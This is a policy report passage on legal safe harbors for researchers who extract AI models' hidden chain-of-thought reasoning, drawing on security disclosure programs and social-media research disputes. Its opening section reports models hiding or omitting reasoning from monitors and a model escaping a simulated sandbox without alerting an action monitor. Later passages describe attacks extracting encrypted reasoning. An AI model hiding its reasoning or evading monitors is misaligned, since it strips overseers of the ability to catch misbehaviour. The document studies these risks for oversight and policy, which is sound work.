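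OpenAI says it did not intend Astra to write out less of its reasoning, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) mentions media reports that Astra uses a "looped transformer", a design that lets a model do more reasoning before it writes anything down. OpenAI has not fully confirmed the reports. If they are right, the design weakens one of the main arguments for monitoring, that a model has to write out long calculations because it can't fit them into a single pass.

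AISI published its own measurements on December 2. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than the institute expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

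In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can access, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped without an alarm in about one run in six. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off.

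This experiment shows that watching actions alone can miss a lot, but not that a monitor reading the reasoning would have caught the same escapes. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong, which is when access to the hidden text should help most.

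Google DeepMind also says that its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, is harder to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning is still "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", as quoted in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*.

Critics of a right to probe can fairly say that hidden reasoning is becoming less valuable as evidence, but people cannot measure that decline without reading the reasoning. Outsiders learned about the problem with Astra without extracting anything because OpenAI and AISI both reported it. If neither had reported it, outsiders would have found it much harder to discover.

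### The disclosures of 2026

Matthew Green, the cryptographer who challenged section 1201 in court, began studying encrypted reasoning in May 2026 as a weekend project, which he describes in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. He found weaknesses in how OpenAI and Anthropic protected the encrypted blocks of reasoning, and he showed that the length of a model's reasoning can reveal information the model was instructed to keep secret. He did not manage to read the hidden reasoning itself.

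Green was using OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, for much of the work. Partway through, Codex made him stop and submit photographs of his driver's license, after which OpenAI certified him as a "cyber researcher". When he later wanted to look for the companies' secret instructions to their models, both Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code refused to help. He switched to Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.6, which did not refuse. OpenAI later linked Moonshot to the July copying campaign.

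Green reported both findings through the companies' bug bounty programs. OpenAI said it could not reproduce them, and his scripts arrived too late to change the outcome. Anthropic said it saw no security implications but might warn programmers in its documentation. Green thought Anthropic's decision was reasonable and took the two replies as permission to publish. He still urged both companies to stop the blocks from working outside the session and account that produced them.

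In August 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues published *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, which described the attack that recovered users' credentials from encrypted blocks posted online. They credited Green's earlier research and informed the companies before publishing. The companies then blocked the attack.

These events are a good argument for outside research. Neither company treated Green's report as urgent, yet within about three months other researchers had built on it and found a serious risk to users. OpenAI now ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it, which is close to what Green had recommended. If it had done so in May, the July campaign might have been harder to carry out.

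Companies could draw a different lesson, because Green's post appeared before that campaign and he said he hoped someone else would take the work further. There is no evidence that the people behind the campaign used his post, though they could have. Even so, Green had offered both companies the chance to fix the problem before he published.

Text that outsiders recover is also weaker evidence than the transcripts METR read. Panfilov and colleagues could not guarantee that their text matched the original word for word, although its length usually agreed closely with the token counts the companies reported. A researcher in case C who used such text to accuse a model of deception would face the same doubt. The company could check the text against its own records, if it still had them and was willing to disclose what it found.

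### Whether the terms deter researchers

No published survey seems to have measured how many researchers have avoided studying hidden reasoning because of the terms. Most of the evidence of deterrence comes from individual cases, such as OpenAI's 2024 warning emails about hidden reasoning. The cases of the researchers who held back in testing Baidu's chatbot and the artist whom Midjourney suspended were not about hidden reasoning.

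These cases show that company rules and penalties can slow and narrow research, but none of them documents an abandoned study of hidden reasoning.

Green's account suggests that technical obstacles may matter more than contracts. He mentions an identity check and tools that refused to help, but no threat of a lawsuit or suspension. His approval as a "cyber researcher" let him continue for a while, but it gave him no safe harbor and did not prevent later refusals. Those refusals did little for security, since he could use another company's model. They probably hinder researchers with less time or skill much more.

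There is better evidence that research on hidden reasoning continues. Panfilov and colleagues published a detailed attack on three of the world's largest AI companies, under their own names. No AI company is known to have sued a researcher for extracting hidden reasoning.

Much research on chains of thought does not require extraction. OpenAI has publicly released its controllability test, and *The First Few Tokens Matter* comes with public code. Researchers can run such tests on open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose reasoning is fully visible. OpenAI did this itself to study how training affects a model's control over its reasoning. In one small open model, that control fell more than tenfold during training.

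Open models can't fully stand in for closed ones, though, and even findings about closed models go out of date quickly. A few months after OpenAI's reassuring results on 13 models, Astra turned out to be much harder to monitor.

Published papers are also a biased sample. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the University of Tübingen and the security company Snyk contributed to the August paper. They may be able to get legal advice and continue working if they lose an account. A student who depends on one account for a thesis has more reason to be careful, and if that student chose a safer topic, the published literature would not show it.

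Almost all of this evidence predates OpenAI's explicit ban on extracting protected reasoning. The August research probably broke OpenAI's older rule against circumventing safeguards, so the new clause may not change much for people already willing to take that risk. It could matter more to cautious institutions such as universities, whose lawyers might once have called the rules ambiguous but can now point to a clause that explicitly forbids the research.

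The terms probably discourage some researchers, but nobody has shown that they have prevented an important discovery about hidden reasoning. OpenAI's technical defenses now look like the bigger obstacle, since they stopped almost every attempt in its latest internal test. A promise not to sue or suspend researchers would not help anyone who can't get past those defenses.

### What data would help

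Companies could find out fairly easily how much raw reasoning helps monitors catch misbehavior. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI already compares how often monitors catch misbehavior when given different information, such as only the reasoning or only the actions. It could add a monitor that sees the actions and the summaries that customers get. If that monitor caught nearly all the misbehavior, there would be little reason to protect extraction in case C.

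Real incidents would be a better test than staged ones, but few have public findings so far. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent inquiries to establish how an agent's reasoning evolved and whether it tried to deceive people. If companies allowed such inquiries after every serious incident, investigators could record which conclusions depended on the raw reasoning.

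Measuring deterrence would require a survey that includes people who never started a study. The survey should ask what stopped them, because the remedy depends on the reason. A legal safe harbor would help people who feared a lawsuit, and a technical safe harbor would help people who feared losing an account. Only access to the reasoning text would help people who were stopped by the encryption.

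OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which has much stronger defenses, three days before its new ban took effect. If outside research on the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models declines in 2027, counting papers before and after the ban won't by itself show whether the ban or the defenses caused the decline.

Companies also have enforcement data that nobody else can collect. OpenAI could publish how many accounts it closes for suspected extraction, how many users appeal, and how many turn out to have been doing research. It closes so many accounts that even a low error rate could affect many legitimate users. OpenAI and Anthropic could report how often they reject a finding about hidden reasoning that later proves important, as happened with Green's.

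## What safe harbors for security researchers have achieved

Computer security researchers have had safe harbors for more than a decade. Outsiders have reported almost 59,000 vulnerabilities under the Pentagon's safe harbor. There is good evidence that programs with safe harbors get flaws reported and fixed, but it is much less clear how much the promise of legal protection contributes. A typical program also tells researchers where to send a report and assigns someone to fix the flaw, and nobody seems to have tested these parts separately.

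### Who grants protection, and from what

The simplest safe harbor is a promise in a company's vulnerability disclosure policy. The fullest versions authorize the research and waive the same kinds of claims as the legal safe harbor proposed for AI in 2024. Weaker ones promise only not to take legal action. Neither kind can prevent a prosecutor from bringing charges, or another business from suing if the researcher also accessed its system.

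US government agencies make similar promises about their own systems. In 2016 the Pentagon ran a short bug bounty called Hack the Pentagon. That November it opened a permanent program for reporting flaws, according to the DoD Cyber Crime Center, which runs it. In September 2020, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies too. CISA (2020) said it particularly wanted to make reporting easier for the public.

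An agency that adopts the wording of CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* agrees to treat research as authorized, and not to recommend or pursue legal action, if the researcher makes a good-faith effort to follow the policy. This is stronger than a promise not to sue, because hacking law depends on whether the access was authorized. If somebody else takes the researcher to court, the agency promises only to "make this authorization known". The agency also judges the researcher's good faith, because the order, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, protects research that "the agency concludes" was a good-faith effort to follow the policy.

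The Netherlands relies on guidelines and on prosecutors' restraint. Its National Cyber Security Centre has set rules on which ways of testing government systems it considers friendly or hostile, according to Stories of Purpose, a website about The Hague. Since 2013, Dutch prosecutors have had a policy on people who hack a system to expose a flaw. They ask whether the person served an important public interest, went no further than necessary and had no less intrusive option. Like the US charging policy, the Dutch policy doesn't stop companies from suing.

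Belgium made ethical hacking legal under certain conditions on February 15, 2023, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025), a legal guide. A law that took effect in October 2024 kept those conditions and clarified them. For most systems, researchers don't need the owner's permission, but they must notify both the owner and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium within 24 hours of discovering a potential flaw, and send full details within 72 hours. They may do only what is necessary to show that the flaw exists, and may not publish the details without the centre's consent. If the centre doesn't answer a formal request to publish within 90 days, the researcher can assume it has no objection.

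A researcher who meets the Belgian conditions has a defense to several crimes, including unauthorized access, copying data and intercepting communications, as well as some protection in civil law. The researcher can use this procedure even if the owner has its own disclosure policy. The centre reviews whether the researcher followed the rules, but only the courts can make the final decision.

In December 2025, Portugal changed its cybercrime law so that it can exempt unauthorized access and interception if the researcher acts solely to find vulnerabilities and improve security (ThaiCERT, *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems*, 2025). Researchers must not seek an economic advantage or violate personal data protections (Infosecurity Magazine, *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*). The exemption is part of criminal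 law, so it probably doesn't stop a company from suing for breach of contract.

| Design | Who grants protection | Acts covered | Main conditions | Claims removed | Effect on third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | Testing the systems it lists | Follow its reporting rules and avoid harm | The company's own | None |
| US agency policy | Each agency | Testing the government systems it lists | Report promptly and stop on finding sensitive data | The agency's own | The agency confirms that it authorized the research |
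| Dutch prosecution policy | Prosecutors | Hacking to expose a flaw | Serve the public interest and go no further than necessary | Criminal charges, at prosecutors' discretion | Companies can still sue |
| Belgian law | Legislation | Access, copying and interception, among others | Report within 24 and 72 hours, and publish only with consent | Listed crimes and some civil liability | Applies to everyone, but only under Belgian law |
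| Portuguese law | Legislation | Unauthorized access and interception, among others | Seek no economic advantage and respect personal data | Criminal liability | Binds prosecutors, but companies can probably still sue over contracts |

### What the programs have produced

The Pentagon's program has the largest published results. By February 2026, 5,607 researchers had reported 58,981 vulnerabilities, and the program had processed 31,835 actionable reports, according to the DoD Cyber Crime Center (2026). SC Media's *Vulnerability reports to DoD reach 50K* noted that the Pentagon had resolved more than 27,000 of the reported flaws by the time it received its 50,000th report in 2024. That is evidence the program worked, because outsiders found real weaknesses in military systems and the Pentagon fixed them.

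The number of reports is a poorer measure of success, since almost half seem to have given the Pentagon nothing to act on. It also fell from 7,349 in 2022 to 4,456 in 2025, the latter figure from the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). Researchers may have already found the easy flaws or lost interest.

A smaller program at the Department of Commerce provides a better test, because auditors tried to reproduce the flaws that the department believed it had fixed. The department's Office of Inspector General reported in *Audit of the Department's Vulnerability Reporting and Resolution Program* (2025) that the program had accepted 77 reports since 2023. The department had fully fixed 57 of the 71 flaws marked as resolved. Auditors could still reproduce five of the others exactly where researchers had reported them, and nine elsewhere on the same website.

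The department missed its own deadlines about 35% of the time. In 2024 it was late fixing three of the five most serious flaws, but only four of the 20 medium ones. But its average time to fix a flaw fell from 106 days in early 2023 to 25 by the end of 2024.

The audit also shows how much a safe harbor can leave out. The department's policy listed 64 websites where researchers could look for flaws but omitted 22 others. The auditors tested those 22 and found potential vulnerabilities on 18. They also found a password to a government system on an outside website that the policy did not cover. They warned that a researcher who noticed the password might not have reported it, or could have faced legal trouble for doing so. The department disputed that it owned six of the omitted sites and replied that it had followed CISA's template.

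CISA also runs a shared platform where agencies can receive reports. According to Bugcrowd, which helps operate it, agencies that used the platform received an average of 155 more reports than those that didn't. This difference can't measure the effect of promising not to take legal action, because the 2020 order required civilian agencies to make that promise whether or not they joined the platform. The difference may come from easier reporting or from the kinds of agencies that joined.

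*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023) interviewed people who look for security flaws in return for rewards. Sixteen, a majority, called programs without a safe harbor risky, and six said they would not consider such programs. Eight recalled legal action against bug hunters. However, five did not think a safe harbor was essential, and participants in another part of the study ranked legal threats as their second least important challenge. The study leaves out anyone who never started because of the legal risk.

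Neef, Schlunke and Hennig (2025), in *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities*, found that adoption of disclosure programs among Germany's 40 largest listed companies rose from 50% in 2023 to over 90% in 2025. They also counted 25 new "security.txt" files, which tell people where to report a flaw but need not promise them anything. The 20% of companies that answered the survey said new EU obligations had encouraged companies to adopt these practices. These figures don't measure how many flaws the companies fixed or whether they stopped threatening researchers.

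There is even less evidence about the European laws. A Belgian government hacking event in 2024 produced 84 unique reports, according to news.belgium.be (2025), but because the event was organized, it provides little evidence of how well the law protects someone who starts without an invitation. Portugal's law took effect only on April 3, 2026, according to ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026). Neither country appears to have published a count of prosecutions that its law prevented.

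Under the Dutch policy, prosecutors declined in December 2020 to charge Victor Gevers, a security researcher who said he had logged in to Donald Trump's Twitter account by guessing the password. They concluded that he had met the criteria for ethical hacking. The decision shows that Dutch prosecutors will excuse a researcher even in a politically sensitive case, but not how often they do so.

None of these programs seems to have published figures on abuse of the protection either. Organizations that receive reports complain more about poor quality than about abuse. Neef and colleagues cite earlier research in which companies that had not yet opened a program worried that they couldn't trust the people reporting flaws. Once their programs were running, they had trouble with poor reports and reports about things the program didn't cover.

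### Researchers who got into trouble

In Germany, researchers can still face prosecution after reporting a flaw. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink et al., 2026), a white paper from the German computer science society GI, describes an IT expert who discovered a serious flaw in Modern Solution's online-retail software. He investigated it himself to protect customers' data. The courts convicted him for accessing password-protected systems, because German law makes no exception for people who want to get a flaw fixed.

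A disclosure policy might have protected him if Modern Solution had promised not to file a criminal complaint. German prosecutors need a complaint for this offense unless they see a special public interest in the case. But a company inclined to punish researchers is unlikely to make that promise. The American order would not have helped, because it covers only government systems.

Belgium's law would have given him a defense even if the company objected, provided he reported the flaw on time and did not publish it without permission. A Belgian court might still have asked how he got past the password, since the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium lists password theft among the methods that may be disproportionate.

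Lilith Wittmann, a German security researcher, found that a flaw in an app belonging to the CDU, a major political party, exposed tens of thousands of records. *Raus aus der Grauzone* (Rudl, 2026) reports that she did not exploit the flaw and gave the party time to fix it before the public found out. She still faced a criminal complaint, though the case ended without serious consequences for her. In her case, a promise by the party not to file a complaint would probably have been enough to protect her.

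Such cases also affect people who never face a complaint. Petersen and colleagues report that volunteers who fear prosecution often avoid contacting a company directly and go instead to Germany's federal cybersecurity office or the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association. Both then receive more reports than they can comfortably handle. This evidence comes from workshops and interviews with researchers, industry and campaigners, not from measurement, but it suggests that fear of prosecution can delay a report without preventing it.

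### Reform in Germany and the United Kingdom

Politicians from several German parties now accept that the law causes more problems than it solves, but they had not changed it by late August 2026. The previous government's reform never got past a ministry draft. Rudl describes the present coalition's promise of legal certainty for security research as a vague statement of intent. Germany's car industry association wants the government to resume work on the reform, according to Elektroniknet's *»White Hat Hacking«*.

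GI recommends making the researcher's intention a central test. It also recommends that the law allow people to make and share hacking tools and punish only their use for a forbidden act. GI considers Poland's law the most liberal in Europe because it explicitly exempts people who act only to secure a system.

In December 2025 the United Kingdom's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a legal defense for researchers under the Computer Misuse Act of 1990. HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* welcomed the moves in Portugal and the UK as important steps, though only Portugal had passed a law by then.

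### What carries over to hidden reasoning

A method for extracting hidden reasoning is a fairly ordinary security flaw, which a researcher can report privately and publish once the company has fixed it. The Pentagon's experience suggests that outsiders will report many such flaws if a company makes reporting safe and easy. The Commerce audit shows that someone should also check the fixes.

This system is harder to apply to the reasoning itself. Once an agency has fixed its website, it loses little if people learn how the old version failed. An AI company that blocks an extraction method still wants the text the researcher already has to stay secret. A 90-day delay doesn't change that, although reasoning from an old model is presumably less useful to a competitor.

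Reporting a method quickly could also end the research in case C, where a safety researcher extracts reasoning to look for deception, because the researcher can't read any more once the company blocks the method. Under Belgium's 24-hour deadline, this might happen before the researcher had read enough to learn anything. Outsiders also couldn't easily check whether the company had fixed a deceptive model. The Commerce auditors could visit the websites and try the old attacks again, but someone checking the model's reasoning would need a new way to read it.

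The usual conditions for good-faith research also exclude much of case C. CISA's template, like the 2024 proposal for AI, requires researchers to stop if they come across confidential material, including "proprietary information or trade secrets of any party". Researchers in case C are looking for such material, whereas ordinary security researchers usually find it by accident.

Belgium's rules would probably protect only the beginning of the study. They define a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and don't allow researchers to go further than necessary to demonstrate it. Researchers could show that the encryption had failed by decrypting one block of reasoning. Reading 300 blocks to find out whether the model lies would be a different investigation, and a lie might not meet the definition of a vulnerability.

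The American template and the Belgian guidance also discourage social engineering, which normally means tricking a person into giving away information. An AI company could argue that tricking a model into repeating its reasoning is much the same. That argument seems weak, but a safe harbor for AI research should settle the question explicitly.

Location also limits safe harbors. Belgium protects research on systems in Belgium, but warns that other countries' laws may apply if any part of the system is abroad, so a researcher in Brussels who probes a model on American servers can't rely on that protection. In the United States, CISA tells agencies not to authorize testing of a supplier's system unless the supplier agrees. An agency that uses a commercial AI model therefore could not invite researchers to extract the model's reasoning without the supplier's consent.

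None of the five designs clearly requires a company to keep a researcher as a customer, so even a law that barred every legal claim against researchers might not stop a company from closing their accounts. This matters less for ordinary software, because researchers can often test a copy on their own computers.

The lack of reported abuse in computer security is also weak evidence that a safe harbor for case C would avoid abuse. A business gains little by posing as a researcher to find a flaw in a rival's website, unless it is willing to use the flaw to commit a crime. It could gain much more by extracting the hidden reasoning of a rival's model, so such a safe harbor could attract impostors that the Pentagon's program is unlikely to attract.

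Some lessons from security safe harbors apply easily to AI. Longpre and colleagues want companies not to be the only judges of good faith, and Belgium's law meets that demand by leaving the decision to the courts while a government agency handles the reports. Scope also matters, as the omitted Commerce websites show. If an AI company's safe harbor covers only its servers and accounts, researchers who study how its models behave will remain unprotected.

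*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) expresses optimism that AI can follow computer security, where early conflicts led to today's disclosure processes. But it notes that the change took time, and that some companies' terms still prohibit security research, occasionally even within their own bug bounty programs. Companies also had a reason to accept outside testing, because each good report helped them fix a flaw they wanted fixed. An AI company benefits in the same way when a researcher explains how its model's hidden reasoning leaked, but it has much less reason to welcome a researcher who wants to keep reading that reasoning.

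## What research access to social media platforms shows

Social media research is the closest precedent for case C, in which a safety researcher breaks an AI company's terms to read hidden reasoning. Platform researchers often look for things the company would rather not publicize, such as how it spreads false claims or who sees which ads. In the United States, these researchers have depended mostly on the platforms' tolerance and, when a platform sued, on judges. The European Union has given them a legal right to data, but platforms have been slow to comply.

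### The Ad Observatory dispute

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, computer scientists at New York University, studied political advertising on Facebook. Facebook published a library of political ads but left out how advertisers had chosen their audiences. In 2020 the researchers released Ad Observer, a browser extension that recorded the ads volunteers saw and Facebook's explanation of why they saw them. About 16,000 people used it, Edelson said in an interview for The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021). The team combined the extension's data with Facebook's library on a public website, Ad Observatory.

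The extension also let the team check the library. Edelson estimated that Facebook caught about 90% of the political ads that advertisers had not declared, which still left hundreds of thousands missing. Comparing hidden reasoning with the summaries users see would be the same kind of check.

Facebook's terms banned automated data collection without permission. The company objected to the project in the summer of 2020 and formally demanded in October that the researchers stop. It disabled their accounts on August 3, 2021. Edelson had told Facebook hours earlier that they were studying disinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Facebook Should Lift Restrictions on Public-Interest Journalism and Research* (2020, later updated). The institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, represented the two researchers. The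 timing looks bad for Facebook, but the company had first objected to the project a year earlier.

Clark (2021), a Facebook product director, gave the company's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*. Clark said the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected data about people who had not installed it. Clark also said Facebook had acted in line with its privacy program under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

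The FTC disagreed two days later. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, Levine (2021), the acting head of its consumer protection bureau, told Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Levine added that Facebook had since acknowledged that the order did not require it to act against the researchers. The next day, three senators asked in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2021) whether the people who had not consented were ordinary users or just advertisers.

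Edelson said they were advertisers, whose pages are public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension twice before recommending it. Mozilla reported in *Why Facebook's claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* that the extension did not collect personal posts or information about users' friends. Mozilla supported the project, but anyone could check the claim because the code was public.

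Facebook's choice of penalty also weakens its privacy argument. It left running the extension whose data collection it had objected to, and closed the accounts the researchers used to get data it had approved, from the official ad library and CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking popular posts. A promise not to sue them would not have helped, because they needed a technical safe harbor that kept their accounts open. WHYY's *How external researchers struggle to understand the ‘black box’ of Facebook* later reported that both researchers were still banned and relied on a partner for data.

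Facebook had offered the researchers an alternative data set on how advertisers targeted ads before the 2020 election, but they had declined it. The senators cited reports that it covered only three months and left out ads seen by fewer than 100 people. Facebook's other research programs had problems too. Social Science One took almost two years to release its first data, and Facebook later admitted that the data contained major errors. After journalists used CrowdTangle for unflattering stories, Facebook broke up the team that ran it. OpenAI's embedded assessors depend on the company's cooperation, much as the users of these programs depended on Facebook's.

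### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

X Corp., formerly Twitter, went further than Facebook and sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had published reports accusing the platform of profiting from hateful content. For one report, CCDH used software to collect posts from ten accounts that Elon Musk had reinstated after buying the company. X also alleged that CCDH had borrowed another nonprofit's login to Brandwatch, a service that analyzes posts under license from X.

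X filed four claims against CCDH in the summer of 2023. It accused CCDH of breaking X's terms by collecting posts automatically, and of violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by using the Brandwatch login. The other two claims were that CCDH had interfered with Brandwatch's contract and induced Brandwatch to break it. X said advertisers had left because of the reports, and sought at least tens of millions of dollars.

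A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024. "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech," wrote Breyer (2024) in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*. California law lets courts throw out weak claims early in lawsuits meant to silence people on public issues. Breyer held that this law protected CCDH's data collection as well as its reports, because gathering news is part of publishing it.

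The contract claim failed because X could not recover the damages it wanted. Under California law, a company can recover only losses that the parties could have foreseen when they made the contract. CCDH joined Twitter in 2019, three years before Musk bought it. It could not have foreseen that Musk would restore banned accounts, that CCDH would write about them, and that advertisers would leave. X also conceded that it had alleged no damages from the collection of posts alone. Breyer thought X wanted compensation for harm to its reputation without having to plead defamation.

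This reasoning would help the researcher in case C, because a company that loses customers over an accurate report would struggle to recover its losses through a contract claim. It would help less if competitors used an extraction method the researcher had published. OpenAI states its concern about copying in its policy, so the researcher could hardly call that loss unforeseeable.

Breyer did not decide whether CCDH had broken X's terms or whether a ban on collecting public posts violates public policy. The ruling therefore does not contradict hiQ's loss to LinkedIn over LinkedIn's terms, and it does not give researchers a general right to ignore a contract.

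X appealed, arguing that the judge had turned a "garden-variety contract- and tort-law case" into one about free speech, according to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024), filed with the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight Institute, asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold the dismissal. At a hearing around the end of September 2026, one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Even if CCDH wins, it will have been defending itself for more than three years.

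### The Knight Institute's safe harbor

The Knight Institute first asked Facebook for protection in 2018, on behalf of five journalists and researchers. It wanted the company to allow automated data collection and research accounts, which researchers create to see how a platform treats different kinds of users. Facebook refused after months of discussion, saying it could not tell good-faith uses from bad ones.

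In January 2022, the Knight First Amendment Institute proposed a law instead, in *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research*. Its draft bill would block both civil claims and criminal liability for people who collect data from a platform, on these conditions:

- They collect public information, information about ads, or another kind of data that the FTC has approved because collecting it would not unduly burden users' privacy.
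- They collect it automatically, from volunteers, or through research accounts.
- They use it only to inform the public about matters of public concern.
- They take reasonable steps to protect users' privacy and, if they create research accounts, to avoid misleading users.
- They do not give the data to a government body or help one with surveillance.
- They do not put a serious technical burden on the platform.

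Anyone could use the safe harbor, with or without credentials. Researchers would decide for themselves whether a project qualified and, if the platform sued, would have to convince a court that it did. The platform could keep its technical barriers and build new ones, but it could not sue a researcher who got past them while meeting the conditions. The draft would not require the platform to keep a researcher's account open, so Facebook could still have cut off Edelson and McCoy.

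Three senators put the draft almost word for word into the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. A U.S. Senate summary of one version describes a second route. A new federal office would decide disputes over research projects, and both researchers and platforms could appeal to a federal court. Platforms that shared data and followed the privacy rules would be immune from some lawsuits over releasing the data. Bill text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee would bar platforms from suing over research, even if the research broke their terms.

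The act stalled in the Senate, according to Tech Policy Press. Representative Lori Trahan, who later cosponsored a bill on audits of AI developers, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to a privacy bill. Congress has not passed any of these protections.

### The EU's two routes to platform data

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to share data with researchers. Article 40 sets out one route for public data and another for data that only the platform can see. Research on either route must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health.

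For public data, researchers apply directly to the platform. They can work at a nonprofit instead of a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and request only what they need. The platform must then give them access without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. No regulator approves the researchers first, so an uncooperative platform can reject them or leave them waiting until someone enforces the law.

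Researchers who want non-public data must belong to a research organization, such as a university, and promise to publish their results free of charge. A regulator vets them in five steps:

1. The researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which for many American companies is Ireland. A researcher elsewhere can apply through their own national regulator, which makes a first assessment and passes it on.
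2. The regulator checks the researcher and the project. Detailed rules that took effect in October 2025 give it 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal request.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets.
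4. A platform that objects must also propose another way to provide the data, or different data that would serve the same purpose.
5. The regulator decides within another 15 days.

The regulator can specify how the researcher gets access, for instance only inside a secure computing environment. It can also end that access if the researcher stops meeting the conditions.

### How Article 40 has worked

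The public-data route has been open since 2023, and X has resisted it the most. The European Commission opened an investigation that December and fined X €120 million two years later, in its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. The Commission objected to unnecessary barriers in X's application process for researchers and to terms of service that banned eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. The fine also covered X's paid blue checkmarks and its advertising archive. X has challenged the fine in the EU's General Court.

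A company's terms can therefore be unlawful when they forbid research that the law protects. This gives researchers a much stronger position than CCDH had in California, where the judge avoided the question.

In October 2025, the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok, like X, had made it too hard for researchers to get public data, often leaving them with incomplete or unreliable results.

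Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit, went to court to get X's public data for a study of the German election of February 2025. A Berlin court ordered X to provide the data about two weeks before the vote. In May the same court rejected the application, finding that the matter had not been urgent enough for an emergency order, although it accepted that German courts could hear such cases. In February 2026, a Berlin appeals court ordered X to give the group data about Hungary's election that April.

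The route to non-public data has a much shorter record because researchers could not apply until October 29, 2025. Regulators have up to 80 working days to decide, so the first decisions could have come as late as the end of February 2026. A platform could then object, and the researcher would still have to do the study.

### Applying these rules to hidden reasoning

Independent vetting is the most useful idea to borrow from Article 40. A regulator could check who funds a researcher's work, whether the researcher has ties to a rival AI developer, and how they will protect the reasoning text. Facebook said it couldn't distinguish good faith from bad. A regulator that examines applicants before they get any data has a better chance of doing so than a filter that checks only their prompts, though someone determined to copy a model might still recruit someone at a university.

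The rule on objections would also help. OpenAI could argue that copies of raw reasoning would expose trade secrets, but it would have to offer an alternative, such as letting researchers read the text on its premises or giving them a sample from an older model. The regulator would then make the final decision, which OpenAI makes itself in its current pilots.

The timetable would need to be much shorter. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within three months of GPT-6 Astra, so an application made on the day the first model came out could still have been pending when the second came out. A regulator could approve researchers in advance for a series of models, so that they wouldn't have to reapply for each release.

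The Knight proposal fits hidden reasoning less well. Its test for adding new kinds of data considers only users' privacy, and reasoning from a researcher's own sessions might pass easily. The proposal has no test for commercial secrecy. That omission is reasonable for social media, because X's value lies largely in its users and nobody could build a rival by copying ten accounts' posts. But rivals can use hidden reasoning directly, so a court that judges good faith only afterwards could be too late to stop someone from copying it.

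Collecting encrypted reasoning from volunteers would be more complicated than collecting data was for Ad Observer. Many programmers have encrypted reasoning on their computers and could agree to donate it. But Ad Observer's volunteers could see what they were sharing, whereas the programmers could not know whether an encrypted block contained a password.

The law on public data is a closer match for case B, in which a researcher studies summaries, token counts and response times. A company shows these to its customers, just as X shows posts to its users. A similar rule could stop AI companies from using their terms to forbid automated studies of this material, without exposing any hidden text. Under the EU's model, researchers who wanted the raw reasoning would have to apply to a regulator, and the model would not protect someone who was refused and then extracted the text anyway.

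## Whether a rule can tell safety research from copying a model

A rule could probably protect most safety researchers without helping copiers much, but only if someone checks the researchers before they extract a large amount of hidden reasoning. In case C, a researcher extracts reasoning from their own sessions to look for deception. In case D, a company extracts it in bulk to train a rival model. Every test to tell them apart sometimes protects a copier or excludes an honest researcher, so a rule has to combine several.

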